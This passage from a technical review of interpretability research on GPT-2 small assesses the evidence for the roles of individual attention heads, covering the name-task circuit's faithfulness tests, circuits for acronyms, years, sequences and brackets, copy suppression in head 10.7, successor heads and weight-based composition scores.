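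The completeness test is meant to catch the opposite mistake, leaving out heads that the model uses. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, a circuit containing only one may be faithful, but removing that mechanism will stop the circuit while the model keeps working. Checking every possible set of heads was impractical, so Wang and colleagues removed random sets, whole classes, and sets built one head at a time to make the mismatch between circuit and model as large as possible. The 26-head circuit did well on the first two kinds of set, where the 13-head circuit did badly. On the third kind, the 26-head circuit's mismatch reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets, heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, spans three classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what mechanism the failure pointed to. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but the test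 doesn't show what is missing.

The minimality results are more useful for judging individual heads. For four classes of heads, they show how well the circuit performs without the whole class and how much performance one head from that class can restore.

| Class | Logit difference without the class | With only one member of the class present |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 8.10: 1.01; 7.9: 0.92; 8.6: 0.86; 7.3: 0.43 |
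| Duplicate-token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
| Previous-token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |

Wang and colleagues measured the effects of heads 5.8 and 5.9 with both negative name movers already removed. Removing 5.8 then lowered the logit difference from 4.07 to 3.83, and removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33.

All 26 heads passed, but the test required a change of only 1% of the original logit difference. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just passed, each changing the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so name mover 9.6 passed even though removing it, with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The evidence for 9.6 comes instead from path patching and its copying score.

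Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra text itself was not the cause. This supports the general account of duplicate detection, but someone could have devised this test without knowing about any particular head.

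### How firm is the figure of 87%?

The 87% depends on several choices in the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with small variations. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit. Averaging over a larger reference set raised the score. Sentences that mention the subject first, like the example, scored higher than those that mention the indirect object first.

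Wang and colleagues proposed a set of connections between heads, but tested it by keeping or ablating whole heads. The most important variation on their test is the one closest to their proposal, in which only those connections carried information from the sentence. The median score was then well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. The connections left out must on balance work against the right answer.

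The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, because the score divides by it. So the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour on the task much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

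### The original list and later ones

Lists of heads credited to this study differ. Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in the abstract on the conference's website. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite a figure in the published version that includes 2.9 as a previous-token head and 11.3 as a backup name mover, neither of which is among the 26. Adding both to the 26 would make 28, but Yamagiwa and colleagues' own list of backup heads includes 11.3 and omits 9.0.

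Yamagiwa and colleagues' other changes, such as replacing 0.10 with 0.5 and dropping 5.8 and 5.9, are based on the heads' scores on random tokens. But for the name task, the original choice of 0.10 has better support. Path patching covered every head and did not identify 0.5, whereas 0.10 alone restored more of the circuit's performance than 3.0 did. Wang and colleagues also found that on ordinary web text, 0.10 attends strongly to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy if that token is a repeated name. A test on random tokens would miss a head that responds mainly to names.

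### One kind of sentence and one measure

All 15 templates introduce two people together, mention one of them again, and stop where the other's name should come. The results show which heads matter in sentences like these, but not whether the model uses the same heads to track people in a long story, or even in a sentence with three names. In the sentences that repeat both names, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and Wang and colleagues did not explain what effect this has.

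The logit difference compares only two words. The right name had an average probability of 49%, so about half of the model's probability went to other words, and the measure ignores how that half was divided. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of its name prompts right, far below 99.3%. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap, because the 99.3% includes every prompt where "Mary" was more likely than "John", even if "the" was more likely than both. Mean ablation narrows the question further because it preserves whatever leads the model to produce a name, so the heads responsible for that may be missing from the circuit.

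The circuit also relies on MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact when they tested the 26 heads. In a separate experiment, ablating the first MLP alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the others together brought it to −1.1. They did not study what the MLPs contribute.

Within these limits, the name movers, negative name movers and S-inhibition heads count as "tested on a task", as do heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 2.2 and 4.11. However, Wang and colleagues did not use the weights to check whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy their positions. The fuzzy and backup heads affect the result, but their roles are less certain.

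The label "name mover" may be too narrow. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated random tokens, a task with no people to track, most of the regular and backup name movers still pushed the model's prediction towards the correct next token, and the negative name movers pushed it away from that token.

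## Heads identified on other tasks: numbers, acronyms, grammar, brackets and facts

If name movers copy more than names, they should also appear in circuits for tasks that involve no people, such as completing acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced how GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". They found a circuit of eight heads, five of which also belong to the name circuit.

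### Moving letters

The model may have memorised common acronyms, so García-Carrasco and colleagues built 800 unfamiliar ones from random nouns, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ". They chose nouns that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, the initial and the rest of the word. On average, the correct letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter, which corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 between the two.

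After the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the next token should be "L". García-Carrasco and colleagues patched in activations from three kinds of altered prompt, each changing one source of information.

Changing "Lender" to "Tandem" showed which heads carry the missing initial. Heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters of the acronym. At "K", these heads attend to the initial of "Lender" and raise the logit of "L", so García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter movers. Head 8.11 has the clearest attention pattern, while heads 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the token just before the initial.

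Changing "Cane Knee" to "Ego Icy" had a smaller effect, spread over more heads. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 move information about one word's initial to the next word's initial, and heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 move it to the end of the prompt. The two initials are two tokens apart, so a head that attended only to the previous token could not link them in one step. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe some of these heads as "fuzzy" previous-token heads, which fits the spread-out attention of early heads such as 2.2.

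Changing the letters already written, "CK", had a larger effect than changing the earlier words. The model can use the last letter to determine how much of the acronym has been written, so it relies less on the longer route.

The heads' weights also support the copying account. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed the embedding of each initial through a head's OV circuit and converted the result to logits. The matching letter stood out only faintly for 8.11 alone but clearly when they added the results for all four letter movers, so the weights are better evidence about the group than about any one head. The heads don't copy the exact token, because the initial of "Lender" is a token that includes the preceding space, while the "L" in the acronym has no space.

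To predict the first letter, the model must find the first of three initials without an earlier letter to guide it. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third initials hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Another possible signal of position is how much attention each initial gives to the start of the text. Heads can attend only backwards, so this attention generally falls as the text goes on. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these attention weights between the first and third initials in other heads, 8.11's attention shifted substantially. Swapping the position embeddings as well made the model favour the third letter over the first.

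Finally, García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated all 144 heads and restored the eight in stages. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight brought performance back to the full model's level. This is strong evidence that the eight heads can determine which letter the model writes. But all 800 prompts have the same layout, so the test could miss heads that lead the model to write any capital letter, as on the name task.

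### Copying a false statement

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model copies a false statement from the prompt or recalls the fact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". All 10,000 prompts were based on facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. With it, the model ranked the false answer above the true one 96% of the time.

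Familiar heads determine the outcome. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and backup name mover 10.10 favour "Google", while the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, account for most of the heads' contribution towards "Apple". Both groups attend to "Google", and the negative heads favour "Apple" mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". The study therefore doesn't identify a head that recalls who developed the iPhone.

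An intervention supports this account. According to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), Ortu and colleagues strengthened, at specific positions, the attention of heads that favour the true answer. The share of true answers rose to about 50%, as expected if the heads lower the logit of a word they attend to. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reproduced the finding that a few late heads largely determine the outcome in GPT-2 small.

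### Carrying a year forward

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They added up the probabilities of all later years and subtracted those of all other years. The model averaged 81.7% on this measure, where 100% is perfect.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching with altered prompts in which the start year ended in "01". Head 9.1 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects on the answer. The MLPs relied on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1, which attend from the end of the sentence to "32" and pass it on. The MLPs in layers 9 to 11 then raise the logits of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year, the score was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's. When the circuit received "01"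 and the rest of the model received the real year, the score fell to −36.6%.

Four of the seven heads, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, are among the model's five strongest induction heads. GPT-2 splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so at the second "17" an induction head should attend to "32" and raise its logit. The four heads can do this without being specialized for numbers.

Raising the logit of "32" doesn't directly help, since this measure doesn't count the year the war began as a valid end year. Head 9.1 may have a direct effect because it tends to raise the logit of the number after the one it attends to, and 33 is a valid answer.

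Earlier in the model, heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the first four MLPs contribute to the information stored at "32". Their exact role is unclear, as is the form in which the later heads pass on the year. When Hanna and colleagues removed all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from those later heads' outputs, the score fell only to 64.7%. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which returns to the task, describes the mechanism as "partially reverse-engineered".

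The circuit also works on price ranges, where it recovers 88.9% of performance. But it is active in the wrong places too. After a sentence such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts later years. (Two plot captions in the study name heads 7.11 and 8.10, but the text makes clear that they should be 7.10 and 8.11.)

### Finding the next item

Head 9.1 has a more specific role in tasks that involve continuing a series. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) used prompts that give three people's birth months as February, March and April, then stop where a fourth person's month should come. They also used similar prompts with numerals and number words, and measured the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item given.

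To find each circuit, Lan and colleagues mean-ablated one component at a time and left it out unless performance fell below 80% of the full model's. The three circuits contain 23 different heads, but they focus on five. The table gives the percentage fall in the logit difference when they removed each head from the circuit, and when they removed it from the full model.

| Head | Numerals: circuit / model | Number words: circuit / model | Months: circuit / model |
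|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
| 1.5 | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | not in circuit / 13 |
| 4.4 | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

The 80% threshold determines the size of the circuits, and Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well. The evidence is stronger for the five main heads because they recurred in most versions, but their importance depends heavily on the task. Removing head 0.1 from the full model barely affects its performance on numerals but almost eliminates its preference for the right number word.

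The evidence for what each head does is weaker than the evidence that it matters. Lan and colleagues used prompts that mixed months in the right order with numerals in random order. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In head 4.4, only the months attended to one another, so 4.4 seems to respond to items in sequence. Head 7.11 attends from the end of the prompt to recent items and may pass on information from the earlier heads, but it also behaves like a previous-token head. These roles are inferred from attention plots. Lan and colleagues think 0.1 responds to the repeated wording of the prompts, which fits its label as a duplicate-token head.

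The evidence for head 9.1 is stronger. When Lan and colleagues passed numerals from 1 to 97 through its OV circuit, the next number was among the top five outputs 87% of the time, compared with an average of 3% across heads. The prediction also depends on the MLP in layer 9. Removing it lowers the logit difference by 71% to 84%, and the right answer usually becomes the top prediction only after that MLP.

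Gould, Ho and colleagues found the same head, 9.1, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, using the seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". When they converted each head's output to logits, only 9.1 ranked the right day above the other six for all seven prompts. Head 10.3 mostly copies the day in the prompt, yet mean-ablating it did more harm than ablating any other head. Gould and colleagues suggest that it helps by pushing days above irrelevant words.

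They then tested a model reduced to heads 9.1 and 10.3 and the MLPs in layers 0 and 9. It got all seven days right, but only after they forced both heads to attend entirely to the given day. In the full model, head 9.1 puts only 0.21 of its attention on that day. The experiment shows what the two heads can do with the right input, but seven prompts are a small sample.

Heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8 also help in the full model, apparently by preparing the information at the end of the prompt. Head 6.9 copies the given day even more strongly than head 10.3, and it proved useful when Gould and colleagues used a harsher ablation.

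The two studies report different results for head 9.1 on months, probably because they scored it differently. Lan and colleagues compared the months with the whole vocabulary and found that the head doesn't output months when given a month. For "August", its top outputs include "eighth" and "ninth". Gould and colleagues compared the 12 months only with one another and found that the head favours the right next month in 11 of 12 cases.

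### Verbs and brackets

The evidence from grammar is much weaker. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* tested whether the model gives a higher probability to "walks" than to "walk" after "Alice". On prompts like this, the simplest in the paper, a circuit of 12 heads was right 65% of the time and the full model 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so there was little performance for the circuit to explain.

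For harder prompts, the study added heads until the circuit came closer to the full model. With plural subjects, 23 heads reached only 53%, against 88% for the full model. With all the complications combined, the circuit grew to 125 of the 144 heads and reached only 80%, against 100%. A circuit that contains most of the model is weak evidence about any one head. Each search started from the original 12 heads, so their presence in every larger circuit isn't significant.

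The study labels heads using attention heat maps of four short sentences. Heads 0.8 and 1.0 "scan" for the subject, 1.1 tracks the word "and", and 0.4 and 6.0 do not respond to the subject. But the maps show attention from the verb's own position, when the verb is already in the text, and the model has to predict the verb one position earlier. The study also warns that some heads may simply be attending to the first token or to a name.

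Mathwin and colleagues (2023) call their circuit for predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small "preliminary", and it has no entry in the table below.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested bracket closing with lines of code such as "print(str(501", which needs two closing brackets. GPT-2 has a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so the model must choose between four tokens. It was always right when the answer was one or two brackets, right 49% of the time for three, and never right for four.

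Rai and colleagues converted each head's output to logits and counted how often the right token scored highest of the four. Twelve heads reached 70% for at least one number of brackets. Head 9.10 did so for both one and two brackets, and the other eleven did so for only one number of brackets.

This is weak evidence that the eleven heads count brackets. A head that always favours the three-bracket token would score 100% when the answer is three, whatever came before. Head 7.6 passes the threshold for four brackets even though the model never gets that answer right. Rai and colleagues also found that heads often raise wrong tokens along with the right one. They brought the model's accuracy on three brackets close to 100% by amplifying up to 60 of its highest-ranked heads together, but that doesn't show what each head does.

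### New heads and second labels

The table grades each role by the report's four standards. When an intervention shows that a head matters but only attention patterns or similar evidence suggest why, the table lists the effect and the proposed explanation separately. None of these roles reaches "explained on ordinary text" based on these studies.

| Task | Heads | Proposed role | Standard of proof |
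|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | Copy the next initial | Tested on a task |
| Acronyms | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11, 5.8 | Carry earlier initials forward | Importance tested, with small effects; role described |
| False statements | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.10 | Raise the answer given in the prompt | Scored |
| False statements | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the answer given in the prompt | Tested on a task |
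| Greater-than | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1 | Pass on the start year | Tested on a task |
| Greater-than | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Contribute to the information stored at the start year | Importance tested; role described |
| Sequences | 0.1, 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 | Detect repeats (0.1) or items in a series (1.5, 4.4); pass them on (7.11) | Importance tested; role described |
| Sequences, weekdays | 9.1 | Raise the next item | Tested on a task |
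| Weekdays | 10.3 | Copy the given day | Tested on a task |
| Weekdays | 6.9, 8.1, 8.6, 8.8 | Supply context for the answer | Importance tested; role described |
| Verbs | 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6, 6.0, 9.4, 10.0, 11.4, 11.6, 11.7 | Various, such as scanning for the subject | Described |
| Brackets | 1.1, 1.4, 2.6, 4.5, 5.3, 6.3, 7.6, 8.5, 9.10, 10.3, 10.5, 11.8 | Favour the right number of closing brackets | Scored |

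Eleven heads have a label from the stronger studies but none from the attention tests or the name task: 0.3, 1.0, 1.5, 4.4, 7.11, 8.1, 8.8, 8.11, 9.1, 10.3 and 11.4. Another 18 have labels only from the verb and bracket studies: 0.4, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.1, 2.6, 4.5, 5.3, 6.0, 6.3, 7.6, 8.5, 9.4, 9.10, 10.5, 11.6, 11.7 and 11.8. Counting those 18 as heads with known roles would be premature.

Many heads' second labels describe the same behaviour on different material. Heads 9.9 and 10.10 copy letters and company names as well as people's names, and the four induction heads pass on a year in the same way that they handle random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads in both the name and acronym circuits. Head 8.11, which is new to the record, copies both initials and years.

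Other heads have second labels that are harder to reconcile with their first. Head 8.6 steers attention away from a repeated name in one task and helps to predict a weekday in another. Head 5.8 is a fuzzy induction head in the name circuit, but in the acronym circuit it carries information about earlier initials. Head 0.5 responds to repeated tokens, but it also helps to represent a year that appears only once.

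## Single heads studied on ordinary text: copy suppression and succession

Testing a head on more tasks can show that its first label was too narrow, but not what the head mostly does. GPT-2 small was trained on a huge range of web text, and very little of it looks like a name prompt. A task study starts with one kind of text and looks for the heads that matter there. To find a head's main role, researchers have to start with the head and measure its effect on text they haven't chosen to suit a theory.

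The most thorough study of this kind examines head 10.7. This head lowers the logit of the right name on the name task and the logit of the false answer on prompts with a false statement. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) propose a general rule that would explain both effects, and test it on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data.

### Copy suppression, step by step

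Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The account has three steps:

1. Prior copying: earlier parts of the model predict that the next token is "love", which has already appeared in the phrase.
2. Attention: at "and", head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love", because the model is currently predicting that token.
3. Suppression: the head lowers the logit of "love".

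This leaves "war" as the top prediction. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, that without head 10.7 the model predicts "love" again. The head also lowers the logit of "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the correct next word is "passwords".

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of places in OpenWebText where the head helped the model most. These places account for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token already in the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases qualified.

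They read the model's predictions partway through its layers with the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer.

Most of the head's effect goes straight to the logits. Mean-ablating this direct effect raised the model's average loss, about 3.03, by 0.0102. Ablating only the head's effects through later parts of the model raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are small, as one would expect for a single head out of 144. The rest of the analysis deals with the direct effect because it is the larger of the two.

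### Evidence from the weights

If the account is right, it should be visible in the head's weights alone, without running the model on text. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by its "effective embedding", the output of the first MLP when it receives only that token. Later heads seem to identify tokens mainly from this output. Deleting the original embeddings from the residual stream after the first MLP slightly lowered the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

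With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and $E$ for the effective embeddings, the two calculations are:

$$\text{output:}\quad W_U\,W_{OV}\,E \qquad\qquad \text{attention:}\quad W_U^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,E$$

Each gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. (The second formula treats each token's unembedding vector as a query.)

Each column of the output table lists the logits that the head adds when it attends only to one token. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the token's own entry should be among the lowest in its column. For 84.70% of tokens, it is one of the ten lowest. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

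The attention table shows which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match is the same token earlier in the text. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only looked for copies of the current token might also score highly. To check this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with effective embeddings as the queries, which represented the current token rather than a predicted one, and the match became much weaker.

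Head 3.0 shows the opposite pattern. The token represented in the query has a median rank of 2 among roughly 50,000 possible matches when it is the current token, but about 1,900 when it is a predicted token. This is evidence from the weights that head 3.0 does detect duplicates, although Balogh reclassified it.

### What the 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from head 10.7 except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. They imposed two restrictions:

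- Sources: at each position, the head may use information only from the 5% of context tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the contributions from all other tokens with averages.
- Output: from each remaining token, the head may only lower that token's own logit direction. They deleted everything else it wrote.

In the "All's fair" example, the restricted head can still attend to "love" and write against "love", but it can do almost nothing else.

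They compared the model's predictions before and after the change using KL divergence. If $\pi(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $\pi'(t)$ is its probability after the change, then

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}, \qquad \text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{restricted}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean-ablated}}}$$

where the bars denote averages over OpenWebText. The divergence is zero if the predictions don't change. Suppose that mean-ablating the head's direct effect changes the predictions by an average of 0.0100. A score of 76.9% means that the restricted head changes them by only 0.0023.

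The 76.9% is therefore a share of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, not the share of the time that it suppresses copies or the share of its attention that goes to predicted tokens. The table shows how the result depends on the restriction and the measure.

| Restriction on head 10.7 | Measure | Effect preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and output | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Output only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
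| Sources only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Sources and output | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Sources and output | Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention based only on the predicted token's direction | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

Most of the missing 23.1% comes from the restriction on output. One likely reason is that the head also suppresses related words. For example, when it attends to "prisons", it may lower the logit of "prison" most. In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another word with the same root. The restricted head can't fully reproduce this behaviour, although it is broadly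 consistent with copy suppression.

The two loss figures differ because head 10.7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. When McDougall and colleagues averaged the changes in loss, letting increases and decreases cancel, the restricted head preserved 82% of the effect. When they averaged the absolute values of the changes, it preserved only 45%. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If the head halves the probability of a token from 0.0002 to 0.0001, the divergence hardly changes, but the loss rises by 0.69 wherever that token comes next. The account therefore explains the head's effect on the model's main predictions better than its effect on the loss on each token.

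Zero is also the wrong baseline for judging 76.9%. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in layers 9 to 11, but many of the others kept more than half of their effect under these restrictions, so a score of 50% would be poor evidence of copy suppression.

McDougall and colleagues explain what the head does when it suppresses a token, but not exactly when it will do so or how strongly. This is the largest gap in their account. The restricted head still uses the attention weights that the full head computed, so the 76.9% doesn't measure how well those weights can be predicted. When they recalculated the weights using only the direction of each predicted token, they preserved just 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two parameters for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The head's queries must contain other important information that nobody has identified.

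### A new reading of the negative name movers

On the name task, copy suppression works without information about people or grammar. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so "Mary" becomes a predicted token that has already appeared in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers the token's logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with input from sentences with unrelated names. Head 10.7, which had attended mostly to the right name, then attended almost equally to the two names, with an average difference of 0.08. The difference for head 11.10 was 0.0006. Which name both heads suppress therefore depends on a signal from the name movers, although the direction that represents the predicted name carries only part of it.

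The same rule explains head 10.7's high induction score on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that the induction heads predict and suppresses it. In the 2023 version of *Copy Suppression*, head 10.7 ranked first among all the heads tested, both for suppressing the right name and for suppressing the repeated token. "Copy-suppression head" is a better label than "negative name mover", which accurately describes what the head does on only one task.

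The case for head 11.10 is less complete. The accompanying post describes it as a copy suppressor "to a lesser extent" and attributes the 76.9% to both heads, but in the paper that figure belongs to 10.7 alone. On ordinary text, the main evidence for 11.10 is that it responds to what 10.7 has already done. Ablating 10.7's effects on all later parts of the model raised the loss by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when its connection to 11.10 was left intact. This makes sense if 11.10 suppresses a token less once 10.7 has lowered its logit. However, the KL divergence hardly changed. Head 11.10 probably suppresses copies, but the evidence meets only the standard of "tested on a task".

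The reason a model would learn such a head is uncertain. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or stop the model from becoming overconfident. Their evidence on confidence is hard to interpret, because they report that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence but also that removing it makes the model underconfident, the opposite of what one would expect. A third idea is that the head counteracts a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models with separate matrices.

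### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues describe heads that map an item in a natural order to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the successor head is 9.1, which the weekday and sequence studies had also identified.

A succession score tests whether a head would output the next item in a sequence if it attended only to the current one. Lan and colleagues adapted it from the copying score used for the name movers. They started from the item's representation after the first MLP and checked whether the next item, rather than the same one, was among the five highest logits. Head 9.1 scored 90.63% on number words, slightly higher than on numerals. The average across all heads was 2.97%.

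The score doesn't require the right answer to come first, and head 9.1 often raises several nearby items. For "78", its top three outputs are "79", "80" and "81", while for "six" they are "seventh", "eighth" and "seven". It also put the original numeral among its top five outputs 59% of the time. Lan and colleagues found that only this head turned a month into the next ordinal, such as "February" into "third", though it did so for only 31.25% of months. Head 9.1 seems to represent position in an order, but it doesn't always choose the right kind of word.

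The first MLP matters because it turns the raw embedding of "Monday" into a representation that the head's OV matrix can map towards "Tuesday". *Successor Heads* traces the step for numbers to a set of "mod-10" features, directions that represent a number's remainder after division by 10. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 would share one such feature. The researchers could change a successor head's output by adding and subtracting these features. They report the mechanism across several architectures, so it may well apply to head 9.1.

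Gould and colleagues obtained direct evidence from GPT-2 small using seven weekday prompts. Removing the first MLP did more damage than removing any other MLP. Their reduced model of two heads and two MLPs also needed the MLP in layer 9, which lowers the logit of the given day. Without it, the reduced model failed on two prompts, once by producing "Tuesday" without its leading space and once because the given day's logit remained too high.

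They had fixed both heads' attention on the given day, so this test did not examine when head 9.1 attends to it. In the full model, Gould and colleagues found that the word "tomorrow" increases the head's attention to the day. Adding five times the word's unembedding vector to the residual stream after layer 8 raised that attention from 0.21 to 0.59, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0.03.

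None of these experiments shows how head 9.1 behaves on ordinary text. *Successor Heads* examined a successor head on natural language, but in a Pythia model. That head was polysemantic, with several distinct, interpretable roles. Head 9.1 may also have other roles, but a result from Pythia can't establish which. Anthropic researchers, writing on Transformer Circuits Thread, found several successor heads in another small model, and they too did not determine which contexts the heads act in. Their methods ranked the same head first, but a quick attribution method otherwise agreed poorly with ablation and with scores based on the weights.

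### How many heads have had this treatment?

The work on copy suppression in head 10.7 is a useful standard for a finished entry. It identifies which tokens the head uses and what the head does to them, the weights support both claims, and an experiment on unselected text measures how much of the head's effect these claims explain. The entry still lacks a full explanation of the head's attention. For head 9.1, there is good evidence about what it writes, but nobody has measured what share of its effect on ordinary text is succession.

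By this standard, head 10.7 is the only one of the 144 that counts as "explained on ordinary text". Not all researchers have adopted the newer name. In their 2026 list of head classes, Yamagiwa and colleagues still call 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers, and they include no class for successor heads.

Balogh's work on repeated tokens comes closest to a similar study of other heads. On Wikipedia text, heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 almost never missed a repeat across 35,998 pairs of matching tokens. But Balogh tested only attention and did not measure how much of each head's effect on that text came from detecting repeats. That share may be modest for head 0.1, because ablating it raised perplexity more on sentences without a repeated word (5.6%) than on sentences with one (3.8%).

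## Roles read from the weights: which heads are built to talk to which

The weight tables for head 10.7 describe what one head does by itself. Weights can also show which heads could pass information to one another. Because the weights are the same for every text, this evidence doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, but it shows only which connections are possible. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair can feed into the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible links.

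### Two measures of overlap

Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score, which measures how much of what one head writes a later head can read. Let $A$ be the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, and let $B$ be the later head's $W_{QK}^{\top}$ for a link to its queries, $W_{QK}$ for its keys or $W_{OV}$ for its values. Then

$$\mathrm{CS}(B, A) = \frac{\|BA\|_F}{\|B\|_F\,\|A\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head can read nothing that the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang proves that if one of the two heads were rotated at random, the squared score would average exactly 1/768, whatever the sizes of the weights. A typical chance score is therefore about 0.036.

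Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few heavily weighted directions can dominate this score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights and compares only directions. The earlier head's $W_O$ can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and each of the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ reads from another. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first two, and so on up to $\theta_{64}$. The kernel is

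$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces, and two random subspaces score about 5.3.

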